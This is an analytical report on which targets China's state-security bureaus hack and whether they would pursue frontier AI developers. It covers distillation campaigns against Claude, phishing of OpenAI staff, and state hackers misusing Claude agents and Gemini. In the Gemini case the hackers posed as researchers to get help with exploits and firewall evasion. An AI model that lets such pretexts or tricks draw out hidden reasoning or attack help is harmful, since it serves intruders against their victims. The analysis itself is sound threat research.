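The theft of turbofan technology is the best example. In December 2009, the Chinese state-owned company Comac agreed that CFM, a joint venture of GE and the French company now called Safran, would develop an engine for its C919 airliner. The Justice Department alleges that the hacking began no later than 8 January 2010, when the Jiangsu group broke into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine manufacturer in Los Angeles. Andrew Erickson (2011) reported that Comac had displayed a half-scale model of its own planned engine, the CJ-1000A, in late June 2011, and said it had already tested prototype components. So during the hacking, a Chinese state company had a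 specific use for knowledge of the foreign engine.

The choice of victims supports this reading more strongly than the one-month gap does. Several made parts for the same engine, and one of the bureau's two recruits inside the French manufacturer infected a company computer with malware from his handler. That effort suggests the bureau chose its target deliberately. The gap is weaker evidence because the hackers wanted Capstone's website as well as its data. They used the site as a "watering hole", a legitimate website on which hackers plant malware to infect visitors.

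None of this shows who ordered the thefts. CrowdStrike inferred from timing and need that Comac "likely tasked" the MSS with them, according to Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019). CrowdStrike also called the process by which state companies tell the intelligence services what technology they lack "relatively opaque", in a passage quoted in Paganini's *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years* (2019). Beijing has denied the broader American accusation of state-backed theft of intellectual property, as CyberScoop's *DOJ unseals charges against 10 Chinese nationals for hacking aerospace companies* noted, but this general denial does not explain why the hackers chose these companies.

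China's 2015 and 2016 plans made biomedicine a priority sector, but they could not have anticipated COVID-19, so they don't explain why hackers targeted people working on the disease in early 2020. In January, Li Xiaoyu, one of the two Guangdong hackers, was scouting a vaccine developer. A month later, an officer of the Shanghai bureau was choosing researchers' mailboxes for Xu Zewei to open. The officer's exchange with Xu is direct evidence that the bureau assigned targets. Li's scouting is more ambiguous, since he also hacked for money. The Hainan hackers had shown a similar interest in outbreaks. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that they sought research on Ebola, MERS, HIV/AIDS, Marburg virus and tularaemia. In this field at least, collection priorities seem to change with events, and a bureau can act on a new priority within weeks.

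In the railway case, prosecutors allege that the Hainan hackers collected foreign information to help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts, for example on large high-speed rail projects. Railways are one of the plan's sectors, but the choice of targets suggests that the bureau wanted to help sell Chinese trains abroad rather than close a technology gap. It hacked a prospective customer and a political party with a say in the decision, not the foreign train makers that had the technology. In 2015 the State Council already counted high-speed rail equipment among China's breakthroughs.

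In all three examples, someone in China had a particular need at a particular time, and such needs are a better guide to what the bureaus target than whether a plan names the industry.

### Other reasons for choosing a victim

Much of the hacking had no industrial purpose. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes the MSS as seeking political, economic and personal data. According to China Leadership Monitor, the ministry began with a domestic focus and has kept it. These aims explain the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management more simply than a Chinese plan for health insurance does. Kozy says the MSS has used data from such bulk thefts to choose later intelligence targets.

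The i-Soon indictment gives examples of this political demand. The Justice Department alleges that in June 2018 the company's chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, sold the MSS access to several inboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry. The MSS was particularly interested in them because they held correspondence with the US State Department. In late 2022 Chen, by then a former employee, tried to sell the MSS inboxes from South Korea's foreign ministry, the most attractive of which belonged to a South Korean office in the United States. i-Soon also sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency in October 2017, without success. Diplomacy and espionage, rather than an industrial plan, explain all of these targets.

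i-Soon also stole data on speculation, which makes it harder to tell whether its targets follow China's technology plans. The company had more than 100 employees at times and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021. It sold to at least 43 bureaus across at least 31 provinces and municipalities. These bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another, so material that one did not want might still interest another. i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for an inbox, and more to analyse the contents. After its hackers took emails from the New York State Assembly in 2022, staff offered them to several MSS branch offices and tried to interest officers with a message from members of a religious group that China bans.

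A sale of this kind shows that a bureau wanted the material, but the bureau may not have chosen the victim. An offer shows only what the seller thought a bureau might want. i-Soon's income depended on guessing well, but it could still be wrong.

An offer to sell access can also prompt a state customer to direct further hacking. i-Soon broke into an email server at a large American religious organisation and gained access to about 200 addresses. When its staff tried to sell the access, at least one state customer responded with further interest and direction. An analyst who saw only the later hacking would think a bureau had chosen the target itself. The same could happen with technology, although the indictment gives prices for email inboxes but no comparable prices for source code or engineering designs, and the buyers' known interests were mostly political.

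Hackers targeted other victims for personal profit, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working With the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges of some victims in the Guangdong case. Kozy thinks the ministry overlooks its contractors' crimes in return for the intelligence it wants.

Private hacking occurred even in the tightly focused Jiangsu case. One of the bureau's hackers, Zhang Zhang-Gui, gave a friend variants of the malware that the group had used on Capstone. The friend then attacked a technology company in San Diego for more than a year and a half. The bureau's hackers also targeted the company, to steal its commercial information and to use its website as another watering hole. The company is therefore a victim in a grade-one case for three reasons, and only the theft of commercial information might relate to a technology plan.

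Hackers used the San Diego company partly to reach other victims, as they did with Capstone. They used the domain registrars in the Jiangsu case and the managed service providers in the Tianjin and Hubei cases the same way. Counting them as evidence of an interest in information technology would exaggerate how well the victims match *Made in China 2025*, which includes "new information technology" among its sectors.

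Finally, some organisations became victims because they ran vulnerable software. Vanderlee (2022), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described at least five groups linked to China that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers between January and March 2021. Three seemed to choose their targets carefully. Others scanned the internet widely and broke into tens of thousands of servers in almost every industry. A list of industries hit this way mainly shows who used the software. The hackers may have become selective afterwards, when they decided which mailboxes to read. The messages between Xu and his officer are therefore better evidence of what the Shanghai bureau wanted than the full list of servers would be.

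### How requirements reach a bureau

For targets to follow the plans, someone also has to turn a national goal into an instruction to a provincial officer. Mattis (2016), in *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States*, gives the clearest account of the top of the system. The Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission ultimately govern the intelligence services. The minister of state security also sits on party "leading small groups", which coordinate policy on particular subjects. Mattis says the services "presumably" learn about important requirements when these groups meet. The groups he names cover foreign affairs, Hong Kong and Macao, Taiwan, cults and stability. None covers industrial technology, though he does not claim the list is complete.

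Mattis quotes a widely used Chinese definition of intelligence, from the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, as the knowledge needed to solve a specific problem. He rejects the idea that Chinese intelligence collects everything and sorts it later. This view of intelligence as targeted fits the engine thefts well but fits i-Soon's speculative hacking poorly, unless the bureaus set specific requirements and leave contractors to guess what they are.

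There is less evidence about how the provincial bureaus are directed. Joske reproduces a chart from a 1995 MSS textbook showing central ministry units guiding their provincial counterparts. He thinks this suggests that provincial operations can reflect central priorities, but says it is not known how the ministry coordinates and controls the provincial organs in practice. Schwarck quotes a head of the Yunnan bureau who wrote in 1997 that his officers had to seek instructions from local party committees on all their deployments. The bureau head also urged them to use their own initiative.

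This makes the Jiangsu case harder to explain. The engine campaign ended before the reform of 2016–2017, so on Schwarck's account the bureau still answered mainly to provincial leaders, yet it was pursuing technology for a national airliner. The ministry may have told the bureau to get the technology, or Comac may have approached the bureau. The bureau's location may also have helped, since the French manufacturer had an office in Suzhou, in the same province. Mattis says that only a few provincial departments routinely collect on the United States, and that the others mostly exploit opportunities that pass through their territory. He was writing about human spies, but his description fits this case because the bureau recruited two employees in Suzhou.

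China also doesn't assign every technological need to the MSS. According to Mattis, the largest part of its effort to acquire foreign science and technology runs through a specialised bureaucracy outside the intelligence services, which catalogues and distributes technical information. An article in War on the Rocks also describes several professional systems working in parallel, with technology acquisition as one of them. CrowdStrike's account of the airliner includes joint ventures and forced technology transfer as other routes. A technology can therefore rank high in a state plan without any bureau receiving an order to steal it, particularly if China can get it more easily in other ways.

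## Would AI models and research fit what the bureaus collect?

China's government has treated AI as a national priority since July 2017, when the State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Made in China 2025*, issued two years earlier, had not given AI its own sector. In August 2025 the State Council added "AI Plus", which the translator Cowhig (2026) describes as a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. Its six areas include scientific discovery, manufacturing, medical diagnosis, law enforcement and AI assistance to developing countries. The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in 2026 continues the programme.

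AI Plus covers so much of the economy that almost any victim would match it, which makes it as poor a guide to the bureaus' targets as the earlier plans were. The goal of leading the world in AI is a better guide, because few companies hold what China would need to reach it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, lists five leading American developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If a bureau had broken into one of them, the choice of target would be strong evidence of purpose, as it was when the victims made parts for a single airliner engine. The nine cases include no such break-in. The plans show that people in China have a use for what these developers hold, but they don't show that anyone has asked a bureau to get it.

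### The minister's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article about AI in China Cyberspace, the journal of China's internet regulator. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a strategic industry. He lists six risks, putting the threat to the Communist Party's political security first and a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence second.

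Under the second heading he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he presented them as a sign that AI is making it much more efficient to find software flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He saw this as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

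The article shows that the head of the MSS knows these models by name and takes them seriously as tools of attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also sees a wider message in it, that Beijing needs to move faster in using AI to find flaws and to defend itself (Dima, 2026, *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*). An agency whose leaders hold this view would benefit from a copy of either model.

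But Chen's article hardly changes the odds that his officers are trying to steal AI models. He would probably have written much the same thing either way, and he would have kept any order to steal them secret. He wrote nothing about China's own offensive operations. The MSS is also a counterintelligence service that often warns the public about foreign threats, and he published the article eleven days before a planned meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Chen's article in effect drew a red line before the two governments' talks on AI safety.

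### What each asset is worth

The table compares what an AI developer holds with the closest thing that the bureaus' hackers took or used in the nine cases.

| Asset | Economic value | Intelligence value | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Saves the cost of training a model | Lets an agency use and study the model unobserved | Genetic-sequencing technology and data (Hainan) |
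| Training know-how | Helps engineers build the next model | Reveals a rival's progress and plans | Data on an airliner engine (Jiangsu) |
| Source code | Saves engineering time and may stretch scarce chips further | Exposes weaknesses in access controls | Code from at least six companies (Guangdong) |
| Customer conversations | Contain customers' trade secrets and plans | Reveal what officials, companies and dissidents are working on | Mailboxes (Shanghai, i-Soon) |
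| Models that find software flaws | Can be sold as security products | Provide a supply of zero-days | A zero-day that an officer gave to a hacker (Guangdong) |
| Chip and data-centre details | Help rivals design chips and build computing clusters | Help a saboteur find weak points | Access to companies working on processors (Tianjin) |

Weights, like genetic-sequencing data, are expensive to produce but fit in a file. However, a laboratory needs years of further work to turn sequencing data into a drug, while anyone with enough suitable chips can run stolen weights at once. In this respect weights are more like the unreleased video game whose code Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi took, which was also a nearly finished digital product. But there is no sign that a bureau wanted the game, so no single theft is a good precedent for weights.

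There is a better precedent for stealing know-how. Jet-engine makers and AI developers both learn largely by trial and error, and outsiders find it hard to reconstruct what they have learned. The main difference is who would benefit. In the clearest industrial cases, the likely beneficiaries were an aircraft maker, a shipbuilder and a railway business, all state-owned. China's best-known AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are private companies, and the nine cases contain little evidence of a bureau stealing technology for one.

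This difference may not matter much if the state depends on the private companies' models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes American officials who say DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. CNAS adds that the party's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers. If so, the MSS may have its own reasons to want these companies to improve.

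The record is better evidence that hackers could steal source code than that the bureaus wanted it. Li and Dong could find valuable code in unfamiliar networks, but they also stole for profit, so their thefts are weak evidence of what a bureau wanted.

Customer conversations fit the record best, because they contain much the same material as the mailboxes the bureaus sought. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of forwarding its own users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude. According to Dima, the requests included Chinese military surveillance images and confidential information from Chinese technology companies. For counterintelligence reasons, the MSS would want to know who had leaked such material. A list of people in China who use a foreign model would also resemble the spreadsheet of a newspaper website's visitors that i-Soon sold to the police.

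The precedent for models that find software flaws is nearly as direct, since the Guangdong bureau supplied Li with a zero-day. A model that reliably finds such flaws would give a bureau many more.

Hackers can use a model this way without stealing it. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic could see what the group was doing because it used the company's service. Hackers with stolen weights could work unobserved and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

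Chip and data-centre details have the weakest precedent, although China clearly needs computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. But the same article quotes Matt Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, as saying that China cannot produce advanced chips at scale, and stolen designs alone would not solve that problem. The closest comparison for sabotage is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that CNAS says prepared footholds in American critical infrastructure, but the group does not appear in any of the nine cases.

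The record is therefore better evidence that a bureau would want conversations and flaw-finding models than that it would want weights or know-how for general commercial use. If a bureau did seek weights, it would most likely target a model like Mythos, because that model would directly help its own hackers.

### Cheaper ways to get the same thing

A bureau has less reason to hack a developer if Chinese companies can get what they need without its help. AI researchers publish many of their methods. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese companies are among the largest publishers of such models. Engineers who change employers bring years of experience with them, including knowledge of what failed. CNAS describes Chinese developers as getting computing power by smuggling chips and renting foreign machines, which gives results sooner than stealing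 a chip design. This fits Mattis's point that most of China's effort to acquire foreign technology runs outside the intelligence services.

Such methods, along with China's own research, have kept it close behind. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A stolen model would therefore be valuable mainly until Chinese companies caught up with it. This reasoning does not apply in the same way to secrets that nobody publishes or to models whose developers restrict access.

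### How distillation works

The cheapest substitute for stealing weights is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer writes many prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as fixing faulty code, and sends them to a stronger model. It then trains its own model on the answers, without seeing the stronger model's weights. Each training step slightly adjusts the weaker model's weights to make it more likely to produce the stronger model's answer, word by word.

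CNAS distinguishes four uses of the stronger model. It can write new training examples, or remove errors and duplicates from existing ones. It can also show its step-by-step reasoning, which teaches the weaker model a method as well as an answer. Many American developers hide this reasoning, but users can sometimes trick a model into writing it out. Finally, the stronger model can grade the weaker one's attempts at a problem. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying many solutions and being rewarded for the good ones. Software can check a sum, but judging whether a large program has been translated correctly into another programming language takes a capable model.

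Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and some sell tools that let customers do it. The current dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

### Anthropic's figures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says it instead recognised the campaigns because many coordinated accounts were sending near-identical prompts about the same narrow skill.

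Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", partly from technical data that it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic has not published the underlying data.

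CNAS noted that the three campaigns used similar methods and suggested that they were "possibly coordinated", which would matter here because a coordinator might be part of the state. But Anthropic's account offers a simpler explanation. The developers all bought access from commercial proxy services, and customers of the same kind of supplier would naturally use similar methods.

How much the three developers gained is also uncertain. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. DeepSeek accounted for under 1 per cent of the exchanges, which at Lambert's rates comes to roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens. That is less than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek had used to fine-tune its R1 model. CNAS concludes that even a one-third share of Lambert's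 total would be larger than the R1 dataset "by orders of magnitude", but it would be about 8 to 21 times as large.

CNAS is more cautious about the effect on Chinese models. Measuring it directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that distillation must be helping, because otherwise these companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error". Firms in a fast-moving industry do make such errors, but several are less likely to make the same one for more than a year.

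### The American government's accusations

The White House issued a memorandum on the issue, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported, but argued that they can appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

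In a joint advisory published on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also described a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access cheaply and hide where requests come from. They advised American developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them.

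SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of its V3 and R1 models. The American models it lists as targets include Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those three came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. The advisory is therefore weaker evidence that distillation explains R1's original success than it first appears.

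The agencies accuse the companies, not the MSS. They say only that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop goes further, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. Awareness is a weak claim, since Anthropic had publicly accused three of the companies seven months earlier. The advisory is evidence of what Chinese AI companies want, but on the scale used for the hacking cases it would not establish even a grade-three link to the ministry.

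### Whether distillation is theft

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also said American developers had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to an Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

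The charge of double standards has some merit. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for training models on their work without permission. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* also cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company, xAI.

The ministry's reply does not address how the Chinese companies allegedly got access. Anthropic complains of fraudulent accounts, broken terms of service and evasion of its regional restrictions, and a company can object to these while accepting distillation as a technique. The law is unsettled. Just Security, which favours sanctions, calls it a "novel question" whether model outputs gathered in bulk count as trade secrets. It suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access might fit better because of the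 false credentials.

Whatever its legal status, distillation did not require the companies to break into a developer's network. They bought access to a service and sent it questions, apparently without needing an intelligence service's help. This difference from the bureaus' hacking matters for predicting what the bureaus will do.

### Does distillation reduce the demand for hacking?

There is a good case that distillation gives companies little reason to ask a bureau for stolen weights. It provides much of what they would want from the weights, and they can direct it at the skills their own models lack. They can also distil the newest models, while stolen weights may already be out of date. Distillation carries little risk, too. According to Just Security, the companies have so far faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. A hacking operation needs rare skills, may fail, and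 could lead to indictments and sanctions.

On the other side, the companies' alleged conduct suggests that they badly want American capabilities. They allegedly maintained thousands of false accounts, stripped identifying data from their requests and switched targets within a day of a new release. If Kratsios is right that distilled models fall short of the originals, the companies still don't have all they want. Distillation is also becoming harder, and if American developers follow the agencies' advice to degrade their models' answers, or get better at closing accounts, companies may look for other ways to obtain the same capabilities.

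But the companies' needs would lead to hacking only if an executive persuaded a bureau to help, an official assigned the task, or a contractor stole on speculation and found a buyer. i-Soon's business shows that the last of these happens with email. There is no comparable evidence for AI, and the easier it is for companies to copy a model through distillation, the less a contractor could charge for a stolen one.

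Both cases are partly right, because distillation can replace some assets but not others. It is a fair substitute for the weights of a model that anyone can pay to use. It reveals little about how the developer trained the model or which experiments failed, and nothing about customers' conversations or a data centre's layout. It also fails when outsiders cannot query the model. According to Engadget, Anthropic gives Mythos only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing, and sells a public model, Fable, that has some of the same capabilities. The American agencies say that Moonshot has already distilled Fable. To get the rest of Mythos's capabilities, someone in China would need access through a participant, a comparable Chinese model, or a copy of the weights.

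## Have hackers tied to the Chinese state already targeted AI developers?

In May 2024, hackers whom OpenAI suspects of being based in China tried to infect its employees' computers. OpenAI says they failed. This is the clearest public case of suspected Chinese hackers targeting a frontier AI developer. Security companies have since made broader claims about Chinese spying on AI.

How much we can learn about the bureaus from these claims depends on how firmly the hackers can be linked to the MSS and whether they wanted AI assets. We can grade the link on the same three-grade scale we used for the indictments, but most of the sources blame "China" without naming an agency, which falls short even of grade three. The Chinese army, police and criminals also hack, so a hacker in China may have no connection to the ministry.

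### The emails to OpenAI's staff

Proofpoint, a company that screens email for businesses, was the first to describe the campaign. Its *Security Brief* reports that someone used a free email account to write to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but in October 2024 OpenAI announced that hackers it calls SweetSpecter had targeted its staff. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) gives the same month, malware and attachment, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint with the picture of the email. The two companies are almost certainly describing one campaign, so their accounts count as one piece of evidence.

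The sender pretended to be a ChatGPT user who needed help, and wanted to reach "technical personnel". The attached file, "some problems.zip", contained a Windows shortcut. Anyone who opened it would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while a hidden script installed SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan. The trojan would have given the hackers control of the computer, allowing them to run commands, take screenshots, record keystrokes and copy files.

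OpenAI learned of the emails from what it calls a credible source. Its security team then contacted the employees and found that existing defences had stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. The hackers had also written to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally protect. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes the attempts on both kinds of account as unsuccessful, but the check it describes covered only corporate email.

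The evidence that the hackers were Chinese is thin. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, had studied SugarGh0st in 2023 and found traces of language suggesting that its operators used Chinese. Proofpoint saw the same traces in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old and widely available program typically used by Chinese speakers. Cisco Talos later cited the emails to AI experts as a sign of SugarGh0st's "wider adoption". If several groups use the malware, its presence doesn't show which of them sent the emails. OpenAI wrote only of a "suspected China-based adversary", based on an outside source's assessment. Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI named a Chinese agency.

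The evidence of what the hackers wanted is better. Proofpoint thinks they were "likely" after unpublished information about generative AI, because they wrote to so few people, all AI experts, and asked for technical staff. In the handful of other SugarGh0st campaigns that Proofpoint had seen, the targets included an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body, so someone seems to have picked this AI organisation deliberately. But hackers who wanted customers' conversations would also have started with its employees, so the choice of target doesn't show which they wanted. The ChatGPT theme of the email is weaker evidence than Proofpoint suggests, since a complaint about ChatGPT is an obvious way to get an OpenAI employee to open a file.

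Proofpoint also points to the timing. On 8 May 2024 Reuters reported that the American government was working to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and Proofpoint suggests that hackers may try to steal what Chinese companies can no longer get openly. But Proofpoint's list of technical traces shows that it first observed the malicious attachment that same day, and the hackers could hardly have read the news, chosen their targets and built the attachment within hours. They may have expected restrictions anyway, but the matching dates are little evidence of that.

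OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the emails. Their users had asked how to find systems with a well-known flaw called Log4Shell, how to exploit a large carmaker's infrastructure, and which themes would interest government employees. They had also asked for attachment names that filters would not block. OpenAI was probably one of several targets rather than the group's main one, since the questions concerned other targets and OpenAI says the group was emailing governments around the world at the same time.

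### CrowdStrike's 58 per cent

CrowdStrike (2026) made a much broader claim on 9 June 2026 in a press release headed "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The release announced a report on threats to technology companies from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. According to its most prominent figure, hackers linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, so it benefits when technology companies feel threatened.

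The 58 per cent is a share of state-sponsored activity only, so it excludes attacks by criminals. According to the accompanying blog post by CrowdStrike (2026), criminals carried out 65 per cent of "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector, in which an intruder types commands in person instead of relying on malware. States can therefore account for at most 35 per cent of these operations. One North Korean group, Famous Chollima, carried out 47 per cent of the state-sponsored ones, mostly by getting its members hired as remote IT workers under false identities. All other state groups, including China's, therefore account for at most about 19 per cent of hands-on-keyboard operations against the sector.

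China's 58 per cent and North Korea's 47 per cent add up to more than 100, so CrowdStrike must be counting "targeted intrusions" differently from hands-on-keyboard operations. Neither the press release nor the blog post gives the number of intrusions behind the percentages.

CrowdStrike names five Chinese groups that targeted technology more than any other industry: Murky Panda, Mustang Panda, Overcast Panda, Sunrise Panda and Warp Panda. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for any group it links to China, and it does not connect any of the five to a bureau. Security companies each use their own names for groups, so prosecutors could already have charged one of the five under another name. In that case, the link to the MSS would come from the charges, not from CrowdStrike.

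The blog post describes what three of the groups did. Sunrise Panda targeted technology organisations in East and Southeast Asia, particularly mail systems that might give access to government correspondence. Murky Panda tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations in various sectors, most of them American. Warp Panda exploited software flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access. CrowdStrike doesn't mention a stolen model, training dataset or file of AI research in any of these examples. The interest in government mail looks like traditional espionage, and CrowdStrike says that Chinese hackers also break into technology companies to reach their customers, as the Tianjin and Hubei hackers did.

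The claim about AI is therefore mostly an inference from Chinese policy. In the blog post, CrowdStrike reasons that China wants technological self-sufficiency, so AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target". The press release instead states that China steals them, and quotes Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work on hacking groups, as saying that AI capabilities are "the prize adversaries are after". The release also says that Murky Panda's campaign "impacted" more than 340 organisations. The blog post says only that the group attacked them, and it may have tried passwords on their accounts without getting in.

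Interest in AI may also not explain the attacks. According to the blog post, technology has been the most targeted industry for several years. Hackers presumably had other reasons to target these companies before AI became so valuable, and those reasons remain. The report is good evidence that Chinese hackers often break into technology companies, which the indictments already suggested, but little evidence that they are looking for AI.

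### A group that searched for AI research

Google has published firmer evidence of an interest in AI, though the known victims are not AI developers. The evidence concerns UNC6508, a group that Google describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. (Google uses the prefix UNC for groups it has not yet categorised.) According to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*, the group spied on American and Canadian academic, medical and military research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025, seeking information on defence intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, AI, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare programmes and medical research.

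The earliest known break-in, described in CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected*, was at a medical research university. The hackers exploited a server running REDCap, a survey and database program that many medical researchers use, but Google does not know how they first got into it. They installed a custom backdoor called INFINITERED, used it to collect administrators' passwords, and remained in the university's systems for more than two years.

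The hackers copied the email without using malware. According to Malpedia's *UNC6508*, an entry in a German research institute's catalogue of hacking groups, they altered the rules an organisation uses to check its own messages. Administrators normally use such rules to catch problems such as confidential data leaving the organisation. The altered rules forwarded sensitive messages to a Gmail account the hackers controlled.

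A rule of this kind copies only the messages that meet its conditions, so someone has to decide in advance what to look for. If Google took its list of subjects from those conditions, the list is close to a written statement of what the hackers wanted, and much better evidence of their aims than an analyst's reading of Chinese policy. But AI was only one of the six subjects, and the others suggest a service with a strong interest in military matters.

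The known victims also limit what the case implies for developers. A hospital or military research institute may have models for reading scans or guiding drones, but it is unlikely to hold the weights of a frontier model or the know-how to train one. Patrick Whitsell, a security engineer at Google, told CyberScoop that the known victims are probably only a fraction of the total. Some of the others could be closer to the AI industry.

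Google has not said which part of the Chinese state was behind UNC6508, and the group does not overlap with any other publicly known group. That distinguishes it from the hackers in the nine cases, at least for now. Malpedia reports that Google attributes the spying to UNC6508 with "high confidence", based on shared infrastructure and the choice of victims. Google is confident that one group carried out the separate break-ins, but it has not identified the agency that sent the group.

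Google has also changed its general assessment. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) said that Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the government-backed groups it tracks. On 8 September, Google reported that spies and extortionists had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that this targeting "went beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies", which implies that such companies were among the targets. But its only example of Chinese espionage is UNC6508, a campaign that began long before the spring of 2026.

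### Hackers who used the models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack other companies in a campaign it labels GTG-1002. According to *Google*, an article in the security trade publication MSSP Alert, a group backed by China tried to break into about 30 companies around the world to steal information, and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People intervened at four to six decision points in each attempt.

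The hackers in this campaign used Anthropic's model, Claude, as a tool through the company's service. The campaign is evidence that Claude was useful to them, not that anyone tried to steal it, though people sometimes cite it as proof that China is attacking AI developers.

The attribution also deserves some caution because it depends on Anthropic's own analysis. A developer can see what its users type, how they pay and where they connect from, but usually not who gave them their orders. Anthropic later linked a different campaign to undergraduates in Hunan, so skilled Chinese-speaking hackers who use Claude are not necessarily intelligence officers. Anthropic may be right that the Chinese government backed GTG-1002, but the hackers could have worked for the army, the police, the MSS or a contractor selling to all of them.

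Google has reported misuse of its model Gemini by groups with firmer links to the ministry. In late 2025 APT31, the group in the Hubei indictment, used Gemini to prepare attacks. Its hackers told Gemini they were security researchers trying out a testing tool, then had it analyse ways to run code remotely, get past web firewalls and attack databases at specific American targets. Google also thinks APT41, the group in the Chengdu 404 case, probably used Gemini to translate code and fix faults in its tools. Google says it disabled both groups' accounts.

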